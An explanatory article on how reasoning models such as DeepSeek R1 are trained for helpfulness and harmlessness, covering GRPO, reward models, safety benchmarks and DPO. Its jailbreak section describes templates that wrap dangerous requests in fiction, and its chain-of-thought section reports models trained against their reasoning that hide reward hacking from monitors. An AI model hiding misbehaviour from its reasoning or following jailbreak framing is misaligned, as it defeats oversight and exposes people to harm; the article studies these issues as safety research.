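Dividing by the group's standard deviation isn't always harmful, though. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend lists of items, with a reward based on how many of up to 40 people had named each item. In the worst case, an item named by one person could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One model's training broke down under this reward. But a different model trained stably once the researchers controlled the length of its output, and the division improved its results.

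With 0-or-1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their rewards vary little. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes dropping the division. Lambert points out that dropping it has a drawback, because a very hard question with one correct solution among many failures may be what the policy most needs to learn from.

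DeepSeek kept the division for R1 but doesn't report how much the reward model's scores varied within groups, so the effect on R1 is unknown. The conditions for it were present, however, because the lower temperature made the responses more alike and DeepSeek had removed the most closely matched pairs from the reward model's training data.

### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can carry the policy away from the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. GRPO counters this with a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, which is an earlier version of the policy. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. DeepSeek estimates it from the policy's own responses as

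x − log x − 1, where x = reference probability / policy probability

If the two models are equally likely to write something, x is 1 and the estimated penalty is zero. If the policy has become twice as likely to write it, x is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. If the policy has become half as likely, x is 2 and the estimate is about 0.31.

Training multiplies this estimate by a coefficient, β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which limits how far it can change to increase reward. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1, so doubling a probability adds a penalty of only about 0.0002, far smaller than an advantage of 1.41. DeepSeekMath had used 0.04, which makes the penalty 40 times as large.

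PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token, which can discourage long responses because the penalties add up. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the training objective instead. DeepSeek considered this better for a model that must produce long reasoning.

DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, because a fixed reference would restrict how far the policy could change over thousands of steps. If the same schedule applied to the last stage, the reference was the policy from step 1,200 when the preference rewards began, and the policy from step 1,600 for the final 100 steps. In that case, the penalty slowed the policy's movement between replacements but did not keep it close to Dev3. Together with the low coefficient, this suggests that limiting the preference rewards to 400 steps did more than the KL penalty to prevent reward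 hacking.

Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. DeepSeekMath retrained its reward model on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10% of the older data. DeepSeek does not describe doing this for R1's helpfulness reward model.

### What changed between Dev3 and R1

R1's scores date from January 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The scores are still worth examining because Lambert considers R1 the most clearly documented example of how to train a reasoning model, and DeepSeek published results from before and after the last training stage.

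| Benchmark | What it tests | Dev3 | R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | General requests, scored by a model judge | 62.1 | 87.6 | +25.5 |
| Arena-Hard | Demanding requests, scored by a model judge | 75.6 | 92.3 | +16.7 |
| IF-Eval | Instructions that a program can check | 78.1 | 83.3 | +5.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 78.1 | 79.8 | +1.7 |
| Codeforces rating | Programming contests | 1746 | 2029 | +283 |
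| SimpleQA | Short factual questions in English | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 66.9 | 63.7 | −3.2 |

Among the benchmarks scored out of 100, scores improved most on the two graded by model judges. Dev3 had been behind V3 on both, and R1 finished well ahead of V3's scores of 70.0 and 85.5. The policy therefore overtook the model whose judgments had trained its reward model, at least as scored by another model. On IF-Eval, R1 remained behind V3, which scored 86.1.

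The fall on Chinese SimpleQA shows that a large gain in general helpfulness can come with a loss on a particular kind of question. It doesn't look like a general loss of factual knowledge, since the English score rose.

### Did the preference reward cause the gains?

DeepSeek credits the gains to reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general data, without singling out the preference reward. The earlier stages give some reason to credit the preference reward in particular. Between Dev1 and Dev2, training with rule-based rewards raised the AlpacaEval score only slightly and lowered the Arena-Hard score. More training with similar rules would be unlikely to raise the two scores by 25.5 and 16.7 points.

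But other factors confound the comparison. Dev3 had already learned from about 178,000 general examples, so it may have responded differently to the same rules. Verifiable rewards also still had an effect in the last stage, as the Codeforces rating shows. The supplement links R1's IF-Eval result to instruction-following data in both the last fine-tuning stage and the last reinforcement learning stage, and programs can check such instructions without a preference reward.

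DeepSeek also introduced the general prompts and the preference rewards at the same time. It published no scores from step 1,300, just before they began, so the effect of the last 400 steps can't be separated from that of the first 1,300. It also published no ablation, such as a run without the preference reward, to isolate that reward's effect from everything else in the last stage.

### Training and testing with the same instructions

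DeepSeek took its judging prompt from Arena-Hard, so it trained R1 to give answers that V3 preferred under the same instructions that GPT-4 Turbo used to score the benchmark. Some of R1's gain on Arena-Hard could come from fitting these instructions better rather than from giving answers that users would find more helpful.

The AlpacaEval results suggest that the shared wording isn't the main explanation. AlpacaEval's prompt is quite different, asking the judge to choose the best output "from a human perspective" and to name the winner without writing an answer or explanation. If the shared wording had helped R1 a lot, its score should have improved more on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. But R1 closed about two-thirds of the gap between Dev3's score and 100 on both benchmarks.

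However, the AlpacaEval results can't rule out a broader overlap, because GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks and language models may share preferences that people don't have. DeepSeek showed the judge only R1's final answers to reduce length bias, but this doesn't correct for other shared preferences.

### What human voters preferred

Human votes on Chatbot Arena provide a more independent test. On January 24, 2025, within about a week of its release, R1 tied for first with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in the "style control" ranking.

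LMSYS (2024), the group that developed Chatbot Arena with researchers at Berkeley, introduced style control to separate the effect of writing style from that of content. It adjusts the ranking for the length of answers and for the number of headers, bold passages and list items. When LMSYS introduced it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably. R1's high position with style control is therefore good evidence that people liked its answers for more than their length and formatting.

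The votes don't show how much of this came from the preference reward, because users compared R1 with other companies' models and never with Dev3. R1 also ranked highly in mathematics and coding, where its reasoning would have helped it win votes even without that reward. DeepSeek lists tone among the aspects of style that the adjustment removes, but LMSYS's list of features doesn't include it, so a warm or flattering tone could still have raised R1's rank.

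## How is harmlessness rewarded, and should that reward read the reasoning?

According to its main account of R1, DeepSeek trained a second reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, using individual labels rather than preference pairs. The training data consisted of 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under a set of safety guidelines. In the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning, this reward model scored R1's responses to prompts from a set of 12,000 about harmlessness. It scored the chain of thought as well as the final answer. Some other developers now try to avoid scoring the chain of thought.

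*DeepSeek-R1* is inconsistent about the safety reward model's training data. The main text contrasts the model's "point-wise" training with the pairwise loss used for helpfulness, while the supplement describes both reward models as trained on ranked responses. Both descriptions could fit the same data, since every safe response ranks above every unsafe one. The main text is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and its formula for the safety reward takes a single response as input.

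DeepSeek also doesn't say who applied the labels. V3 is plausible because DeepSeek uses it to review conversations for safety in its public service, but human annotators could have labeled some or all of the responses. If V3 did the labeling, the reward model would tend to miss the harms that V3 fails to detect.

### Why labels suit safety

DeepSeek doesn't give the loss for the safety model. The usual choice for two labels turns the score r of a single response into a probability that the response is safe:

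P(safe) = σ(r)

loss = −log σ(r) if the label is "safe", and −log(1 − σ(r)) if the label is "unsafe"

A score of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88 that the response is safe. The loss is then about 0.13 if the response is safe and about 2.13 if it isn't. A score of 0 gives both labels equal probability, so zero is a natural boundary. The helpfulness model has no such boundary, since only the differences between its scores matter.

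A boundary between safe and unsafe answers is useful because the better of two harmful answers is still harmful. Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and both answers give instructions, but one leaves out a step. A judge would probably prefer the incomplete one, and a reward model trained on that pair would learn to raise the score of a dangerous response. If each answer is labeled safe or unsafe instead, both count as unsafe. Helpfulness has no comparable line between acceptable and unacceptable. For example, it is easier to say which of two condolence letters is better than whether either is good enough.

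The drawback of using only two labels is that "safe" covers both a flat refusal and a careful answer that explains the risk and offers something useful. Bai and colleagues had already found that policies learn to be evasive when their training data doesn't distinguish the two. DeepSeek's reward doesn't seem to distinguish them either, because the helpfulness model never scores responses to harmlessness prompts. Even so, R1 refused only 5.6% of the questions in DeepSeek's own safety test.

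### What GRPO does to the boundary

GRPO removes much of the score's absolute meaning because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four harmful responses, and the safety model gives them probabilities of 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 of being safe. The advantages are again about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first response more likely, even though the safety model gives it only a 3% chance of being safe.

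Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would avoid this, because all four responses would get the same reward and none would gain an advantage. But the policy would then learn nothing from that prompt, whereas the unrounded scores at least push it toward the less harmful responses. DeepSeek doesn't report whether it used raw scores, probabilities or rounded values.

The boundary still helps when a group contains both safe and unsafe responses. A well-trained safety model scores the safe ones clearly higher, so GRPO shifts the policy toward safe responses.

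R1 may have had little of this training. The last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 general prompts, and harmlessness prompts made up about 15% of the pool. If DeepSeek sampled from the pool evenly, those steps included fewer than 2,000 harmlessness prompts.

### How safe was R1?

DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 safety questions. It wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 types of safety problem, then added English translations. GPT-4o classified each response as unsafe, safe or a refusal. To count as safe, a response had to engage with the question and warn the user about the risks. DeepSeek checked a sample of these verdicts against human assessments and found more than 95% agreement.

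The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses. The V3 and R1 columns show results without the external filter that DeepSeek uses in its public service, and the last column shows R1 with the filter.

| Type of question | V3 | R1 | R1 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and prejudice | 20.3 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
| Illegal and criminal behavior | 17.3 | 28.9 | 6.6 |
| Harmful behavior | 17.5 | 32.5 | 13.0 |
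| Moral and ethical issues | 13.1 | 16.9 | 6.9 |
| Overall | 17.6 | 25.2 | 8.5 |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe responses considerably more often than V3. Almost all of the difference came from questions about illegal acts and about harm to people, such as violence, intimidation and privacy violations. The two models were about equal on discrimination. This fits DeepSeek's warning that better reasoning can make dangerous plans more workable. Illegal behavior was R1's second-worst category without the filter, so DeepSeek's claim that R1 handles such questions exceptionally well is true only with the filter.

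These results don't show that the safety reward failed. R1 and V3 share a base model but had different post-training, and DeepSeek published no safety results for Dev3, the version of R1 just before the last training stage. Dev3 might have been much less safe than R1. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether GPT-4o saw R1's chain of thought in this test. If it did, some of R1's unsafe responses may have been unsafe only in their reasoning, which V3 doesn't produce.

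Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe responses to 10.7% of the questions and refused 3.6%. OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe responses to 9.0% but refused half. These figures include any filters the companies applied, so it is fairer to compare them with filtered R1, which gave unsafe responses to 8.5% and refused 27.3%.

DeepSeek's filter first matches the user's message against a list of keywords, then sends any flagged conversation to V3 along with 11 safety standards. If V3 finds a violation, the service can retract the response. Adding the filter cut R1's share of unsafe responses by 16.7 percentage points but raised its share of refusals by 21.7 points. The filter also blocked some good answers, lowering the share of safe, informative responses from 69.2% to 64.2%.

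R1's safety carried over well to other languages. DeepSeek translated the test into 50 languages and gave each response 5 points if it was safe, 4 if it was a refusal and 0 if it was unsafe. Without the filter, R1 scored 74.2% of the possible points and V3 scored 75.3%. Applying the same scoring to the original Chinese and English results gives R1 about 73.7% and V3 about 80.8%. R1 therefore did about as well across the 50 languages as in the two it was trained on, while V3's lead shrank from about 7 percentage points to about 1. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek translated only a sample of the questions into less common languages.

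### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by wrapping a dangerous request in a fictional scene. DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with its test questions.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
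| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Jailbreaks made every unfiltered model in the table less safe, but R1 was by far the worst. Its rate of unsafe responses rose by 60.7 points, compared with 18.8 for V3. Without jailbreaks, R1's rate was only 7.6 points higher than V3's, so ordinary testing greatly understated the difference between them.

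Jailbreaks are difficult for a learned reward because it is less reliable on text unlike its training data. DeepSeek doesn't report whether the 106,000 labeled examples or the 12,000 harmlessness prompts included jailbreaks. If they didn't, the safety reward did little to train R1 to recognize disguised dangerous requests.

The filter stopped most of these attacks, and filtered R1 was less likely to respond unsafely to jailbreaks than to plain questions. One likely reason is that the filter's first safety standard includes an instruction for V3 to watch for jailbreaks and role-play. But DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone can run the model without the filter. DeepSeek recommends that others who deploy R1 add a similar filter.

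### Helpfulness against harmlessness in one reward model

DeepSeek used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. A single model trained on both would be simpler, but the two aims can conflict. If a user asks for someone's email address, a helpful response supplies it, while a harmless one may withhold it to protect that person's privacy.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied what happens inside a reward model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the human comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, which are split into helpfulness and harmlessness sets. For each of six small language models, they trained one reward model on each set and one on both, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 54 reward models.

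The harmlessness models had essentially learned to rank refusals higher. They ranked the correct response first 98.7% of the time when a dangerous request called for a refusal, but 5.8% of the time when a request only looked dangerous and deserved an answer. On an easy set of ordinary requests, they picked the better response 17.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Models trained on helpfulness scored 87.4% on the same set, and models trained on both scored 88.4%.

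The researchers took the cases that at least one of the two specialized models got right and measured the share that the combined model also got right. This share, which they call retention, averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks. It was above 0.84 on several sets of requests that a model should clearly refuse, and as high as 0.96 on ordinary requests. It fell below 0.25 on some tasks where a response looks helpful but doesn't do what the user asked.

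These averages probably overstate what the combined models lost. On one set of pairs where the more helpful-looking response is the wrong choice, the harmlessness models were right 74.3% of the time, the helpfulness models 23.5% and the combined models 21.4%. The researchers conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to superficially helpful responses. A simpler explanation is that the harmlessness models tended to reject helpful-looking responses in general, which would make them wrong on ordinary requests and right on these pairs. If so, low retention on these tasks doesn't mean that the combined models lost a real skill.

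Experiments on the models' internals give better evidence of a conflict. The researchers identified the 10% of neurons (the model's internal units) that were most active on each kind of data, then switched them off. A harmlessness model without its harmlessness neurons lost 12 points of accuracy on harmlessness tasks and improved slightly on helpfulness tasks. A helpfulness model without its helpfulness neurons lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and improved on harmlessness tasks.

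Nearly half of the neurons associated with one aim, helpfulness or harmlessness, were also associated with the other. These shared neurons made up less than 5% of the total but had a large effect on the scores. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these neurons into a combined model, its behavior moved in opposite directions depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model. This suggests that the two aims compete for the same neurons.

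The study used small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and a larger reward model might be able to keep the two aims separate. Still, the results support DeepSeek's decision to train two reward models. The conflict remains because R1 is a single model that has to learn from both rewards. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller could belong in either set of prompts, and DeepSeek's choice of set would determine whether R1 learned to give a good answer or only a safe one.

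### Training the two aims separately

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, propose to keep the aims apart in the policy too. They use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs directly, without a reward model. Starting from the same base model, they train one copy to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, simply by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. They do the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the parameters of the opposite copies gives what they call a preference vector:

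v_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

v_harmless = θ_harmless − θ_harmful

They then add both vectors to the base model's parameters:

θ_final = θ_base + a · v_helpful + b · v_harmless

The weights a and b set the strength of each aim. Developers can change them in seconds without further training, or add a vector for a new aim later.

The team tested the method on three models with three to eight billion parameters and compared it with four other ways of combining the aims. For Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o gave the merged model the highest helpfulness score, 6.09, against 5.94 for the next-best method. But the merged model scored 8.04 for harmlessness, while two reinforcement learning methods that use a separate learned score for each aim reached 8.60 and 8.44. On the other two base models, the merged version was also the most helpful but not the most harmless. So the method makes the balance easier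 to adjust but doesn't remove the trade-off.

It would also be a poor choice for an open-weight model if the developer released the vectors, because a user who wanted harmful answers could set b to zero or a negative value. Liang and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, so it isn't clear how adding the vectors would affect a long chain of thought.

### Which part of the output should the reward read?

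DeepSeek gave the helpfulness reward model only R1's final answer, so that the reward would measure how useful the response was to the user and interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. A chain of thought is often repetitive and contains abandoned attempts, so a reward model that read it might penalize the double-checking that makes R1 good at mathematics.

The safety reward model scored R1's whole output, including its reasoning, because DeepSeek wanted to catch risks, biases and harmful content that arise while R1 is reasoning. Anyone who runs R1 can read its chain of thought, so instructions for making a weapon are as dangerous there as in the final answer. If the reward covered only the final answer, R1 could work out the instructions in its reasoning, then refuse in its answer and still receive a high score.

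Scoring the whole output is also harder. The safety model had the same training settings as the helpfulness model, including the length limit, but it had to score R1's chains of thought as well. Some of these may have been much longer than anything in its training data.

On HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, R1's safety score depended heavily on whether the judge saw its reasoning. Without the filter, R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 when GPT-4o judged the full output and 58.0 when it judged only the final answer, so on roughly a quarter of the prompts GPT-4o judged the reasoning unsafe but not the answer. V3, which has no separate chain of thought, scored 67.0.

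R1's poor result comes partly from HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, which DeepSeek found that R1 handled badly. For example, R1 didn't refuse to write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Such requests could also explain some of the difference between 35.0 and 58.0, because a model might recall lyrics in its reasoning and then only describe the song in its answer. DeepSeek doesn't report scores by category, so we can't tell how much of the poor result or the difference comes from copyright rather than more dangerous material.

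On the other five safety benchmarks, hiding the reasoning changed R1's score by about one point at most, and lowered it on two of them. DeepSeek appears to have run those tests with the filter on, which could mask a difference. But the results don't suggest that R1's reasoning is generally much less safe than its answers.

### The case for leaving the reasoning alone

The main argument against basing the reward on the reasoning is that developers use the reasoning to detect misbehavior. A model that plans to cheat on a software test may write the plan down first, where a person or another model can find it. If training punishes the model for writing such plans, it may learn to stop writing them down and cheat anyway.

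For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. It adds that training favors reasoning that helps the model reach a high-reward answer, so the chain of thought should contain thinking that affects the result.

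Training can still change the reasoning even if it isn't graded. R1's helpfulness reward reinforced both good answers and the reasoning before them, but it didn't depend on how the reasoning looked, so R1 had no direct incentive to make it look good.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced "deliberative alignment" in December 2024. The model learns the text of a written safety policy and practices reasoning about it before answering. During reinforcement learning, a judge model that also has the policy scores the responses. People can therefore read and edit the standard, much like the constitution in *Constitutional AI*, whereas DeepSeek conveyed its standard to R1 through 106,000 labels.

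Deliberative alignment depends heavily on the model's reasoning, but the judge grades only the final answer because OpenAI has a rule against grading the chain of thought. A model can therefore earn a high reward only by responding as the policy requires, and it gets no extra reward for citing the right part of the policy in its chain of thought.

### What happened when training acted on the reasoning

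Google has measured the effect that OpenAI's rule is meant to prevent. It analyzed an existing small run that was not part of any production model to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on the chain of thought.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

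The 61% fall applies to words, and the number of openly discussed hacks probably fell much less. Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the increase in suspicious features. The number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. On these assumptions, someone monitoring the reasoning would have seen fewer signs of hacking even though the model was hacking more.

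Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed about the same throughout that run. Direct pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline in the other run, although the evidence comes from only these two runs.

The result doesn't apply directly to R1. In Google's run, the reasoning was useful as evidence of misbehavior. DeepSeek's safety reward targeted harmful content, and if users can read the reasoning, removing that content is worthwhile in itself. But the same reward could discourage useful evidence. If the safety model gives low scores to text about attacks, for example, R1 might learn to stop writing that a user seems to be planning one. DeepSeek doesn't report testing whether R1's reasoning became less candid during the last stage.

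### Accidental grading

Developers who want to leave the reasoning ungraded sometimes grade it by accident. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that some training runs had broken its rule against this. The runs affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well it could monitor these models through their reasoning, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

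Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, describes one such effect. A model might mention a misaligned goal in 0.1% of its responses and gradually learn to leave it out, while the rest of its reasoning stays the same. OpenAI's general measure of monitorability wouldn't change, even though the most important warning sign had disappeared. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored only 1.5% of the responses, so it would rarely have scored one with such a statement. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they considered this scenario unlikely, but the public evidence doesn't rule it out.

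Anthropic has had similar problems. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error during Claude Mythos's training exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, smaller error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6.

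These incidents are much smaller in scope than DeepSeek's safety reward, which was designed to read every chain of thought on harmlessness prompts. But R1 was trained with this reward for at most 400 steps and on a minority of its prompts, so the total pressure on its reasoning may have been modest.

### Filtering the reasoning instead

A company that runs its own service can also keep harmful reasoning from users by filtering or hiding it, without grading it during training. DeepSeek's filter raised R1's HarmBench score from 35.0 to 89.3 with the reasoning shown, and from 58.0 to 96.3 with it hidden. Because a filter acts after training, it gives the model no incentive to disguise its reasoning.

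This option is weaker for an open-weight model, because users can run it without the filter and read everything it writes. DeepSeek therefore had a stronger reason than OpenAI to train R1's reasoning to be safe. But the finished model scored 35.0 on HarmBench even after training with a safety reward that covered its reasoning, so the reward left much of the problem unsolved.

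## How do other developers of reasoning models do it?

Between them, other developers have dropped or replaced every part of the recipe that DeepSeek used to make R1 helpful. Olmo 3 Think and SmolLM3 learned from preference pairs whose responses no judge had compared. Kimi K2 judged its own responses. Qwen3's reward model learned from human preferences, and DeepSeek itself moved to a reward model that writes an assessment before giving a score.

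### Learning from pairs without a reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, so developers need neither a reward model nor new responses during training. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as a reward model, but computes each response's score from the policy itself:

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen copy of the policy from before training. A response has a positive score if training has made it more likely. The constant β sets how much a given change in probability counts. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

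loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, both scores are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the scores become about 0.07 and −0.07, and the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it would be the same if training halved the probability of the chosen response and cut that of the rejected one to an eighth. DPO can therefore make chosen responses less likely, as long as it reduces the probability of rejected ones by a larger factor.

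A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so length alone can make its score larger. A common variant divides each score by the number of tokens in the response. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant in experiments discussed below.

### Olmo 3 Think and SmolLM3

Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes its training data and code along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage, Ai2 collected 200,000 prompts. It used responses from Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, as the chosen ones and responses from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected ones, without having a judge check which was better.

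For its earlier models, Ai2 used a model judge to rank responses from a large and varied pool of models. It dropped this approach for Olmo 3 Think because few reasoning models with visible chains of thought were available.

About 12,000 of the prompts came from safety datasets, so the same rule also determined what counted as harmless. When one Qwen model refused a request and the other answered it, Olmo learned to do what the larger model did.

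The pairs included the chains of thought, so DPO trained Olmo on both the reasoning and the final answer, whereas R1's helpfulness reward scored only the final answer. Ai2 wanted the pairs to improve reasoning as well as conversation, and much of what Olmo could learn came from the difference between the two models' reasoning.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reported the same choice of models a few months earlier. SmolLM3 has three billion parameters and can answer with or without a chain of thought. For its reasoning mode, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. For the non-reasoning mode, Hugging Face reused the Tulu 3 preference data, which GPT-4o had labeled.

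Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on these pairs with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO that controls whether each response becomes more or less likely, as well as the gap between their likelihoods. Hugging Face found APO more stable and saw higher scores in its own tests, though it doesn't give the figures. The model had become worse at handling long documents, so Hugging Face averaged its parameters with those of an earlier version, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, which restored the ability. SmolLM3 had no reinforcement learning stage, so its preferences came entirely from the pairs.

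### Why the gap can matter more than the better response

Both projects relied on the proposal in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when it could already write something better than both.

In a small experiment, Geng and colleagues started with a Llama model that used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning it on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. They then used DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. The average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When they swapped the labels, the average fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it barely changed. The model had learned to use more headings, and it used far more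 than either response in the pairs. Training on such pairs can push a trait too far because the pairs didn't indicate where to stop.

The effect also appeared with ordinary responses. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that initially scored 76.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that scored 75.7%, and the rejected ones from a 1-billion-parameter version. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 81.5%. According to Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, fine-tuning on weak data lowered it to 46.4%. Copying a slightly weaker model can't fully explain that result, because it is far below the larger Llama's score.

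Across 11 benchmarks, the best of these weak datasets raised the student's average from 57.2 to 63.4. The Tulu 3 preference data, which used models with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments, raised it to 63.0. Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o label their own pairs. It agreed with the rule "the larger model wins" 80.5% of the time, so about one label in five differed, but training on its labels gave nearly the same average, 62.9.

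They also proved a version of the idea for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in space, and its quality α is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the ideal one, so a perfect model has an α of 1. Training moves the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one. The useful part of this movement is

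signal = (α_chosen − α_rejected) · (1 − α_student²)

The teachers affect the signal only through the difference between them, so both can be weaker than the student. With a difference of 0.1, the signal is 0.064 for a student with an α of 0.6, but 0.019 for one with an α of 0.9. A better student therefore gains less from the same pair of teachers. The teachers' errors add noise, which is most harmful when it aligns with the student's own errors. This rarely happens in a space with many dimensions, but a student trained for too long still learns the teachers' mistakes.

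Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen response also mattered until it reached roughly the student's own level. Two datasets made the student worse, both with chosen responses from the 72B model and rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. They suggest that the student couldn't write anything as good as either response, and that DPO lowered the probability of both.

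### What the pairs did for Olmo 3

Ai2 tested its pairs on a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, using ten benchmarks that mostly cover reasoning, knowledge and code. The model averaged 70.3 after supervised fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses lowered the average to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with the same responses paired with those from Qwen3 0.6B, raised it to 72.9.

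Ai2 suspects that imitation failed because the chosen responses were weaker than the examples Olmo had already learned from. But Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, averaged 83.2 and beat Olmo on all ten benchmarks. The experiment shows that training on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses can help even when imitating the chosen ones hurts, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn from responses below its own level. The evidence for that comes from Geng and colleagues.

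Reinforcement learning also gave better results when it started from a model trained with DPO. In single runs on a similar set of benchmarks, the average score was 74.1 with DPO between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 71.9 without it.

The preference pairs lowered the 7B model's score on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, from 79.7 to 75.2. The 32B model's score also fell at the DPO stage, from 83.9 to 80.6. Reinforcement learning with programs that check whether responses follow the instructions then raised it to 89.0.

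Ai2 used a model judge in this last stage. About a fifth of the 105,000 prompts were general conversation, and Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning turned off, scored each response to these prompts from 0 to 1. For some prompts, the judge also had a reference answer. Ai2 used the score as the reward, without training a reward model. It kept GRPO but removed the KL penalty and the division by the group's standard deviation.

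Ai2 credits the judge with protecting conversational quality. When Ai2 trained only on checkable instructions, AlpacaEval scores fell as IF-Eval scores rose, while a mixture that included the judge's rewards kept both high. In a longer run, however, the judge's reward evidently didn't preserve the AlpacaEval gain from DPO. The 32B model's score rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with DPO, then fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1, which continued the run to 2,300 steps, was back at 69.1, although it had improved considerably in mathematics, safety and instruction following.

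### Does a judge still add anything?

Ai2 compared the two ways of making pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, a sister model that answers without a long chain of thought. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks and three of the individual scores. BBH (BigBench-Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Preference data | Average | BBH | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
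| Judged pairs from the previous Olmo | 55.5 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Judged pairs, newer judge and generators | 55.4 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
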